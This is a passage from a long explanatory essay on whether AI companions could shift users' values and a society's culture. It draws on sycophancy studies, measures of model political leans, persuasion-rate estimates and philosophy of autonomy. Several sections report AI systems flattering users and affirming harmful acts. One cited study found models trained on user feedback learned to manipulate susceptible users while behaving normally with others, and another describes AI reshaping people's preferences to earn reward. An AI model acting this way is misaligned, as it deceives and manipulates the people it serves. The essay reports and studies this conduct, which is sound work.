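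When a companion both exaggerates and leans, the two effects on the spread can cancel out, as in the last row, where everyone has moved by the same 0.05 points. This could be the hardest change to notice, because nobody has moved relative to anyone else.

The model leaves out a lot, including people's tendency to return to their old values. In the model, users also always move towards what they hear, but some people in the defence spending experiment by Wise and colleagues moved away from it.

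### How much do models mirror their users?

*Values in the Wild* is the largest study of real conversations, and it comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Huang, Durmus and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and label the values that users and Claude expressed.

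In 64% of these conversations, the user expressed values that Claude could respond to. Claude supported those values in 43% of all the conversations, or about two thirds of that 64%, and resisted them in only 5%.

Claude can support a user's values without mirroring them. The same value appeared on both sides in 20% of the supportive exchanges, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was sycophancy or a sensible response to what the user wanted. Claude was especially supportive of community building and tended to oppose rule-breaking and moral nihilism, so how much it mirrors users depends partly on what they value. The most common values, such as professionalism and clarity, concerned how to do a task well, so the study is only a rough guide to conversations with a companion.

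A companion that remembers its user probably mirrors that user more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of them, and took on a user's perspective more when they had more information about that person. However, a profile did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, possibly because that model was bad at writing profiles, and information about users did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either.

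However, a companion may mirror a stereotype of its user instead of the user's actual views. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between users who state an opinion and users who mention only an identity. In the second case, the model has to infer the user's opinion from their identity before it can agree with them. A churchgoer who supports abortion rights might then hear views more conservative than their own. If this happened often, companions would make people within each group more alike without bringing the groups together.

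Some evidence suggests that models do fall back on stereotypes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which models playing people with unusual combinations of traits expressed stereotypical views instead of the intended ones. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 AI characters from real people's answers to the World Values Survey. More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start. Removing details such as age and religion helped with some models. The characters were talking to one another, but a companion that adapts to a written profile of its user has a similar task.

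Audits of political conversations seem to disagree about how much chatbots mirror users' views. *AI Pandering* (2026) simulated users with different politics talking to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and their stated confidence in the same facts varied with the user's apparent politics.

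By contrast, Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the major chatbots it tested steered people away from extreme positions, even when the chatbots knew a person's politics. Grok steered people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. UnHerd called the analysis "questionable" and disputed its description of Grok.

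Both audits could be right. If λ is 0.8, a socialist and a conservative hear quite different things, which looks like pandering to anyone who compares their conversations. But if the model leans towards the centre, each still hears something more moderate than their own view.

### Does an agreeable AI make people more extreme?

An AI that agrees with everything could make people's views more extreme. The user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false confidence this way.

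Experiments confirm that a sufficiently sycophantic chatbot can have this effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased. The chatbots' one-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while being validated was what people enjoyed.

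But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that the standard models in that research had no effect on political attitudes. Their own experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots bring people's choices closer together. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest or how much money to give someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one.

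The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it did not push people's choices significantly further apart than having no chatbot did. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to polarise people's choices.

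The likely explanation is that even a biased list of arguments contains something new. Someone inclined to keep all the money may get three reasons to keep it and one to share it, and the reason to share may be new to them. The effect was about as strong for moral decisions as for others. Still, these were single choices made with an unfamiliar chatbot. After three years of conversations about the same opinions, a companion may have no new arguments to offer.

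An AI's tendency to agree with its users can also push everyone in the same direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms. In an experiment described in the 2025 preprint, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Sycophantic AI made them less willing to repair the relationship than did a version that did not automatically take their side.

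If a brother and sister fall out, for example, his companion could tell him he was right, and hers could tell her she was right. Each companion would be mirroring its own user, but both siblings would become less inclined to apologise. Repeated over years, this might make people care less about those close to them, though the experiment measured only people's intentions about one conflict.

### Which way do models lean?

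*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most of the leading models were closest to a group of people, about a tenth of respondents, who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Of the 21 models described in detail, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any country.

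The cluster is looser than this description suggests. In the detailed results, the distance between a model and the average person ranged from 0.41 for Hunyuan 7B, a small Chinese model, to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different models may therefore influence their users quite differently. A model's advice may also differ from its survey answers. For example, a model that rates excitement highly won't necessarily tell a user to quit a dull job.

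A study of real dilemmas is closer to what companion users would hear. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 posts from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each post described a choice between two options. GPT-4o labelled the value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose. For any two values, they calculated a winning rate:

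winning rate of A over B = times the model chose A / dilemmas that set A against B

All three models consistently ranked exploration and growth above benevolence and connection, whichever forum the dilemmas came from. For the woman with the frail father, this would favour the job in another city. Chatbot conversations briefly moved people's priorities in the same direction in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. But the models had to pick an option without explaining the choice, whereas a companion can discuss both options and may have information about how close the woman is to her father.

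Political leanings are easier to see. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six models. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, so a strong lean is not inevitable. The test measured attitudes to particular policies, such as the death penalty, rather than values.

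A single company's models can also express different values in different languages. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the topic, the task and the values users expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may come away more encouraged than if they had asked in Russian. Anthropic did not choose these differences and does not yet know what causes them, but they suggest that companions might push different countries in different directions.

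### Users who correct their companions

Some users notice when a companion expresses values they reject, and try to change it. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, collected 77 social media posts complaining about discriminatory remarks by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct theirs. One woman complained that a companion whose profile praised self-reliance had told her a man would always be there for a woman in difficulty. Users tried seven strategies, including gentle persuasion and anger.

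When a user successfully corrects their companion, λ would increase because the companion would express values closer to the user's own. The correction would change only that user's companion, so other users would still encounter the same lean.

The study shows that people can resist an open clash of values, but it can't show how many miss a subtler one, because Fan and colleagues recruited people who had already complained. The woman who objected to the remark about men might not have noticed if her companion had just asked about her boyfriend more often than about her career.

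People who noticed a problem did not always leave, either. One interviewee knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem, but could not give up "the beautiful memories between us". This is some evidence against the exit argument, although the interviewee was objecting to what the companion had said, not to a change in their own values.

### What determines the lean?

Much of a model's lean probably comes from its training data. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then use examples and feedback to make it a useful assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examined why models give such similar answers to open-ended questions. It found that the similarity was present before the second stage, which revealed and strengthened it.

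In one test, a model trained on a single example comparing time to a sandwich still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers when asked for a metaphor. The model learned unusual comparisons only after seeing the same example about five to seven times. This suggests that a small amount of later training may not override a preference learned from the original data, although the test measured metaphors rather than values.

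This may be why chatbots marketed as conservative still lean left. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya with Christian values and conservative principles. In the Washington Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left for a similar reason, since it probably learned from the same data as its rivals or even from their answers. If companion apps also rely on a few companies' models, users could choose among dozens of apps and still encounter much the same lean.

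Training on users' approval should mainly increase mirroring. For example, according to jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter*, GPT-4o became sycophantic because OpenAI had trained it to earn more thumbs-up ratings. When OpenAI replaced it with the terser GPT-5, many users begged for the old model back.

Rewarding an AI for approval can also give it a reason to change what people want. Micah Carroll and co-authors analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). An AI rewarded for satisfying preferences it can influence may get more reward by making people easier to satisfy. Marcus Williams and co-authors tested a related risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were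 only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. A companion trained this way might push many users towards whatever makes them rate it highly, such as valuing its company more.

Competition could make this worse if, as the jasmi.news essay predicts, users flock to the most personalised and least restrictive companions. However, Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Their participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But those participants wanted help with a decision, and someone who wants comforting after a bad day may prefer more agreement.

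Advertising is a more speculative influence. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to keep people talking, which could favour mirroring. It also has a reason to make them want things, which could favour pleasure and status over other values. The East German study gives some reason to doubt the second effect, because years of advertising changed which goods people bought but didn't detectably increase their total spending. But a companion, unlike a television advertisement, could recommend a product as a friend would.

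Owners can also change a model's lean directly by editing its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI used Grok's system prompt to instruct it to assume that some media information was biased (Fortune, 2025). The New York Times tested Grok with questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

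xAI's control was therefore imprecise, but owners may have more success with narrow subjects. In the later Washington Post test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's own. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that xAI's instructions had also led Grok to portray falling fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation. Brazil's novelas may have reduced births without anyone intending it, whereas the owner of a popular companion could deliberately promote larger families to every user at once.

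Other owners publish the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful, honest, thoughtful and caring. This gives users some idea of what they are choosing, though the differences between languages show that a published aim doesn't fully determine what a model expresses.

Governments can push every provider in a country to lean the same way. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered the Washington Post's questions much as GPT-5.5 did, so such rules may affect answers on some subjects while training data determines the others. In the United States, President Trump has pushed for "anti-woke" AI, but according to The Decoder, his push had not changed the models' general leftward lean by the time of the test.

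A lean also has to last for years to move a population far, and model updates may interrupt it. Tunguz (2026) describes a test in which The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey. The results for DeepSeek's R1 model were almost identical to GPT-4o's, but those for a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were very different from R1's. If successive versions lean in different directions, each may undo some of the influence of the one before. But most of the 25 models fell in the half of the results that favours self-expression and individualism, so even people who switch between them could be steadily pushed that way.

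## Would small effects on individuals add up to a change in society?

If AI companions change their users' values only slightly, the shift in the population's answers to an evenly split question would be about half a percentage point on moderate assumptions, which is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. The shift could be several times larger if the influence builds up over years of use, or if it reaches people while they are young and stays with them.

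### How many people does a message persuade?

A campaign can fail to move a town's vote because hardly anyone heard it, or because plenty of people heard it and ignored it. To tell these apart, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced the persuasion rate. This is the share of people persuaded among those who received a message and did not already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of voters, shoppers and donors:

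f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the group a campaign targets and C is a comparison group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that do what the campaign promotes, such as voting. eT and eC are the shares that actually receive the message. y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all, so 1 − y0 is the share left to persuade.

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of the targeted group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / 0.10 × 1 / 0.20, or 50%, meaning the mailing persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

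DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News had a persuasion rate of 3.4% when they compared towns in the same congressional district, and 8.3% when they compared towns in the same county. These estimates count everyone who remembered watching in the past week as the audience. If the audience includes only people who watched for at least half an hour, the rates rise to 11.6% and 28.3%. The data on which towns had the channel also contained the errors that Martin and Yurukoglu later found, so the persuasion rate is very uncertain.

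*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) explains that the persuasion rate is also a rescaled estimate of the effect on people who receive a message only because it is available to them. A rate for people who use a companion because it came with their phone might not apply to someone who went looking for one. A high rate also does not imply a large total effect. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) explains that average effects measure how many people change their minds, while persuasion rates can measure how well a message works on those still open to it.

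### An estimate for companions

Suppose that 30% of a population use companions, which is close to the share of young people in Gallup's survey who had used AI as a companion. Suppose also that using one moves a person's values by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the changes in policy views in the experiment with social media creators, and that 40% of this shift lasts, which is roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect on opinions that remained after a month. Nobody has measured how much companions shift values or how much of that shift lasts.

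0.30 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.012 standard deviations

To turn this into a survey result, suppose that people's positions form a bell curve and that everyone above the midpoint answers yes. Near the midpoint, an upward shift of 0.01 standard deviations changes about 0.4% of people's answers from no to yes. The companions would therefore raise the share answering yes to an evenly split question from 50% to about 50.5%.

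The persuasion rate gives a rough check on these assumptions. A gain of half a percentage point, with 30% of people exposed and half of them already in agreement, implies a rate of 0.005 / 0.30 × 1 / 0.5, or about 3%. That is close to the lowest estimate for Fox News, so the assumed effect is not large by the standards of television, though a vote is probably easier to change than a value.

Half a point can decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by only 0.19 points nationally in 2000, but this included about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537. Martin and Yurukoglu's lower estimates would still imply a gain of 5,000 to 7,000 votes there. Most questions about values have no such threshold, so if half a per cent of people came to value tradition slightly more, there would be no particular immediate effect.

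The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the resulting shift in percentage points. The ranges are guesses.

| Assumption | Low value | Shift | High value | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people using companions | 5% | 0.1 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Initial effect on a user, in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 0% | 0 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Share of users moved in the same direction | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

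The last row allows for mirroring, which could push users in opposite directions and leave the average where it was.

But the calculation treats a companion's influence as a single push that fades, when the companion will be there again the next evening. Suppose instead that each month of use adds a push of 0.1 standard deviations, and that a share r of whatever has built up survives to the following month. The user's total shift then levels off at:

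0.1 / (1 − r)

If r is 40%, the total levels off at 0.17 standard deviations, and the population moves by 2 points. If r is 90%, it levels off at one standard deviation after a couple of years, and the population moves by about 10 points. These figures are not a forecast, because the hundredth conversation in favour of tradition is unlikely to shift a user's values as much as the first. But they do show that persistence matters most when exposure continues. Doubling the number of users doubles the population's shift, while raising r from 40% to 90% multiplies it by five.

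### Why the total might be small

Sociologists have studied persistence directly, though not with AI. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how adults answer the same survey question year after year, such as whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as one who stays at home:

active updating: this year's answer = last year's answer + new influences

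settled dispositions: this year's answer = the person's settled view + temporary influences

Under active updating, a woman who changes her mind after getting to know a working mother starts from her new opinion next time. Under settled dispositions, she drifts back to her old one. In the calculation above, r is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two by interviewing the same people at least three times and checking whether those who changed their answer in the second interview kept the new one afterwards.

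Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using repeated interviews with the same people between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error, and they found little sign that many adults had permanently changed their beliefs or habits. If companions work like the other influences in these people's lives, r is low and the total should be small.

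The settled dispositions model, however, assumes that temporary influences on a person cancel out over time, with one week's news pushing one way and the next week's pushing back. The influence of a companion with a steady lean would not cancel out. Even someone with a perfectly settled view could be pushed away from it for as long as they kept using the companion, and return to it only after they stopped.

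Adults' values may also be less settled than a few years of interviews suggest. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer studies that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. If people change mainly through such transitions, a companion might matter most through the decisions it influences, such as whether the woman with the frail father moves to another city.

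Past attempts at deliberate persuasion also suggest that the total effect would be small. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe studies from the 1940s and 1950s that followed voters through American presidential campaigns. After months of political messages, most were more convinced of the views they had started with, and very few had changed party. Advertising experiments often find no effect. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut its budget.

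But campaigns and brewers have competitors pushing the other way, whereas a user may have only one companion. Personal contact also works much better than print. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven on getting people to vote, door-to-door canvassers had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. A companion is more like a canvasser than a card, although getting someone to vote doesn't require changing what they care about.

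### Why the total might be much larger

Continued exposure can have a growing effect. Martin and Yurukoglu found that the influence of Fox News on presidential elections increased between 2000 and 2008. This doesn't prove that the effect built up within individual viewers, because the channel's audience was also growing. If companion use keeps rising, researchers will have to follow individual users to distinguish a growing effect on each person from a growing number of users.

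Companions are also most popular at the age when people seem easiest to change. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, who still seemed to be acquiring views and habits they would keep. Mediaset's effect on votes was clear among people who had been children when it arrived, but also among the oldest viewers.

A society can change greatly without any adult changing their mind, if young people's views change and then stay that way. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey had dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that changes like this happen mostly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

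This process is slow. Suppose half of each generation grows up with a companion and enters adulthood 0.2 standard deviations more individualistic as a result. On an evenly split question, each new generation would differ from the last one raised without companions by about 4 percentage points. If adulthood lasts sixty years, the whole population would move by only 1.3 points after twenty years and the full 4 after sixty. People would have plenty of time to notice the change, but by the end few of those alive would have grown up before companions existed.

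Companions could also prevent change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personalised AI may anchor people to their past preferences and so slow changes in a society's values. If companions that mirrored their users had existed in 1972, they might have regularly reinforced a view of interracial marriage that some young people had learned from their parents and would otherwise have begun to doubt. A survey would then have found stable values without revealing the companions' influence.

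Finally, companions may affect people who never use them. Gu, Chen and colleagues propose in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026) that habits people form with AI, such as giving curt orders and expecting instant agreement, carry over into how they treat one another. They call this norm leakage. In the clearest evidence they describe, 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI became more demanding, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work 0.24 standard deviations more harshly.

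The unrelated person in that experiment was judged more harshly even though they might never have talked to a chatbot. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence covers only short-term effects, and the experiment concerned manners more than values. But if people who don't use companions picked up even a quarter of the lasting shift in those who do, the half-point estimate would rise to about 0.8 points. Changes in public behaviour may also last longer than changes in private opinion. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, changes in churchgoing, party membership and socialising were more likely to persist than changes in attitudes. If companions affect how often people go out, that effect may last longer than any change of opinion caused by a companion's arguments.

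### Would anyone notice?

No published survey seems to have followed the same people's values and their use of AI over several years. Even a very large one could miss an effect of the size estimated above. Researchers would need to question about 109,000 people in each of two populations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.012 standard deviations between them. Comparing users with non-users would take fewer people, about 10,000 in each group, because the lasting shift among users is larger, at 0.04 standard deviations. But researchers would then have to account for other differences between users and non-users.

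The closest thing to population data comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted value judgements as at risk when a user handed moral questions over to Claude. For example, Claude sometimes called a user's partner or relative "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about.

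Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people giving ratings may also have changed.

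Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and usually could not see what happened afterwards, so their figures can't be used in the population estimate. The figures are also a poor guide to slow influence, because a slight bias in ordinary advice would not count as severe in any single conversation. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, which is a bigger problem for the argument from choice. People who judge companions by how satisfying each chat feels may be choosing more of this influence.

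### When each person's choice makes everyone worse off

Free choices can also produce a result that most of the people choosing would reject. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) showed this for TikTok and Instagram in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that people value both. The researchers then asked about switching the platform off for all participating students at the same university, including the person answering. In that case, users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off and $6 to have Instagram switched off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather their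 campus went without the platform. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might carry out their choices.

The two sets of answers are consistent because they compare using the platform with different things:

value of using it while others do = value of its existence − well-being of a non-user while others use it

For TikTok, this is −$24 − (−$79) = $55. The average user felt $24 worse off because TikTok existed on campus, but would have felt $79 worse off as the only one without it. Joining was therefore sensible, but it made non-users slightly worse off. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it switched off. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

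These figures may not apply to everyone. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% who would pay. Instagram users were more negative in their direct answers than in their payments. The basic pattern still looks real, because it did not appear when Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which people use without caring who else does.

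AI companions could create a different kind of trap from Instagram's. People use a companion alone, as they do a map, so nobody misses a party by not having one. But if a student's friends start spending their evenings with companions, the student has fewer people to go out with, and a companion becomes a better option for the student too. Each of them might prefer going out together, but none could bring that back just by quitting. No one has tested whether this happens, and it would require companions to replace a good deal of time with friends.

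A similar problem could arise with values. If a companion makes someone slightly less patient with others, their own life changes little, so they have little reason to give up a companion they enjoy. But if the same happens to a third of the population, everybody has to live among less patient people. This seriously limits the exit argument, because a user who leaves a companion still lives in a society that other people's companions have helped to shape.

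### Could culture stop serving people?

Some researchers think that small changes could reinforce one another until people lose control of their societies altogether. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not function without human participation. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people believed them and passed them on. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens.

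Kulveit explains the cultural part most plainly in the essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief did not survive the disaster. Kulveit argues that ideas have always depended on human hosts, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them.

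The argument is that AI systems now write, select and repeat ideas, and learn from text that other AI systems have produced, so an idea can spread because it suits AI systems, even if it is bad for people. For instance, a joke about putting glue on pizza went from Reddit into Google's AI answers, then into news stories about the mistake, and from there into more AI answers. If people absorb such ideas through the AI they talk to, including companions, the argument continues, their preferences change. They then vote and spend accordingly, so democracy and markets do not correct the problem. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the start of the whole process, because people use their values to govern everything else.

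The first steps are plausible, but the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A commenter on one of the essay's posts points out that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa believers, yet there are now more than 9 million Xhosa. Ideas that don't depend on a group may neither help nor harm it. Companions also still depend on people to pay for them. A companion whose ideas wrecked its users' lives would lose customers, although this would not filter out ideas that did only mild harm.

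In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control of their culture. This is a good question, because no generation chose its values by vote. Cowen also sees no reason to expect AI systems in different countries to collude against people, and thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely. This point is less relevant to culture, because training on similar text could lead companions from rival companies to all favour self-expression over tradition without any collusion.

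Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the trend, such as culture changing politics and politics then speeding up the adoption of AI, but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička expects conflict over AI long before a society quietly loses its power, and says reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom, is one of the forces that could change that society's course.

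History supports Jedlička's argument, and some users already resist companions that express values they reject. But people can organise only against something they have noticed. Job losses are visible, whereas a small change in what millions of people want, brought about in private conversations, might never become a public issue. Kulveit predicts that losing influence in this way "will probably feel fine", because people will have adopted a culture that regards it as progress. That would explain why people don't protest, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since users would probably be content whether Kulveit is right or wrong.

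## If people chose it, is the change objectionable?

Freely choosing a companion does not make every later change in someone's values their own. A better test is whether they would have accepted the change if they had seen how it was happening. Some changes that companions cause would pass this test, including some that nobody planned. Even when a change is objectionable, it doesn't follow that anyone else should be allowed to prevent it.

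### Why consent might be enough

John Christman accepts in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that no one is self-made, because many influences over a lifetime explain what each of us values. Our values keep changing in adulthood. A lawyer might read a novel about a country doctor, make friends with a nurse and end up retraining. Neither the novelist nor the nurse asked the lawyer's permission to change what she cared about, and she has no complaint against either. If she had talked to an AI companion about her job instead, she could at least have asked it for arguments against leaving.

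Consent also cannot require people to foresee how their values will change. Someone who goes to university or has a child cannot know what they will care about afterwards, but few people would say that they hadn't really chosen to do so.

The alternative to accepting people's choices is to let someone else decide which of their values are real. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore what those people actually want. A government that disliked individualism could restrict both companions and novels on these grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), overriding an adult's choices for their own good shows them less respect than letting them make mistakes, even if outside pressures limit their independence. Overriding those choices may still be justified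 in some cases, despite the loss of respect.

Some people also want to be changed. Christman argues that for any method of forming choices that is said to destroy autonomy, one can imagine a person who freely wants their choices formed that way. For example, a lapsed believer might ask an AI companion to nag her into praying again.

These are good reasons to be slow to restrict companions, but weaker reasons to think users can never have a complaint. The lawyer knew her friend loved nursing, and students expect university to influence them, but someone who opens an app to fill a dull evening may not expect to be influenced. People can also reasonably complain that a friend manipulated them, even if they don't want the law to forbid the friendship.

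### When a product changes what people want

Economists usually judge whether a product benefits people by what those people choose. If someone pays £20 a month for a companion and would have paid up to £50, they are £30 a month better off. This method appeals to defenders of free choice because nobody else has to decide what is good for the buyer. But it assumes that the product doesn't change the buyer's preferences.

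Suppose a widower would have paid at most £10 a month for an AI companion before he tried one. The company gives him three free months, after which he would pay up to £50 a month. At £20 a month, the subscription makes him £10 a month worse off by his old preferences and £30 better off by his new ones. Both calculations are correct, and measuring welfare by willingness to pay gives no reason to prefer either.

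If he has simply discovered how good the companion is, the later figure is the better one. The Beijing students who kept reading *The New York Times* after the payments ended may have made a similar discovery. But if he would pay more because he has stopped seeing his friends, the companion has helped create the need it meets, and his payments would look the same in both cases.

Jon Elster raised a related problem in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Judged by his preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping them from him.

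*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. If a system can change people's preferences, their purchases and the time they spend on it are not independent evidence that it benefits them. The stronger its influence, the more other evidence matters, such as whether people endorse their new preferences on reflection, whether they can reverse them, and how they do on separate measures of well-being.

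In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, people found the warmer AI more engaging but ended up no healthier, which shows why it is useful to measure engagement and health separately. Well-being scores can't settle whether a change in values is objectionable, though. A man who gives up on his career and a man who gives up on his family might score equally well, and it would still matter to both whether their new priorities were really their own.

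### Whose values are they?

Philosophers call people autonomous when they live by values that are their own. All values have outside causes, so the difficulty is saying which causes undermine autonomy. Three influential answers can be tested on the widower's case.

A man used to drive two hours every Sunday to see his daughter. For two years, his AI companion has asked whether he feels up to the trip whenever he mentions it. He now goes once a month, and he thinks people his age should put their own comfort first.

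In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Such an addict can call the craving "a force other than his own", Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view, in which autonomous people can reflect on their desires and accept them or try to change them. The widower's new priority fails this test of endorsement if he feels ashamed every Sunday that he stays at home, but passes if he thinks it over and decides that he has earned a rest after forty years of looking after other people.

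The companion may also have given him the idea that he has earned a rest. His reflections would then need testing in the same way as his desires, and so would any further reflections he used to test them. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses an example of this problem from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. By the endorsement test, her wish to obey is more truly hers than her reluctance to wash up, which seems backwards.

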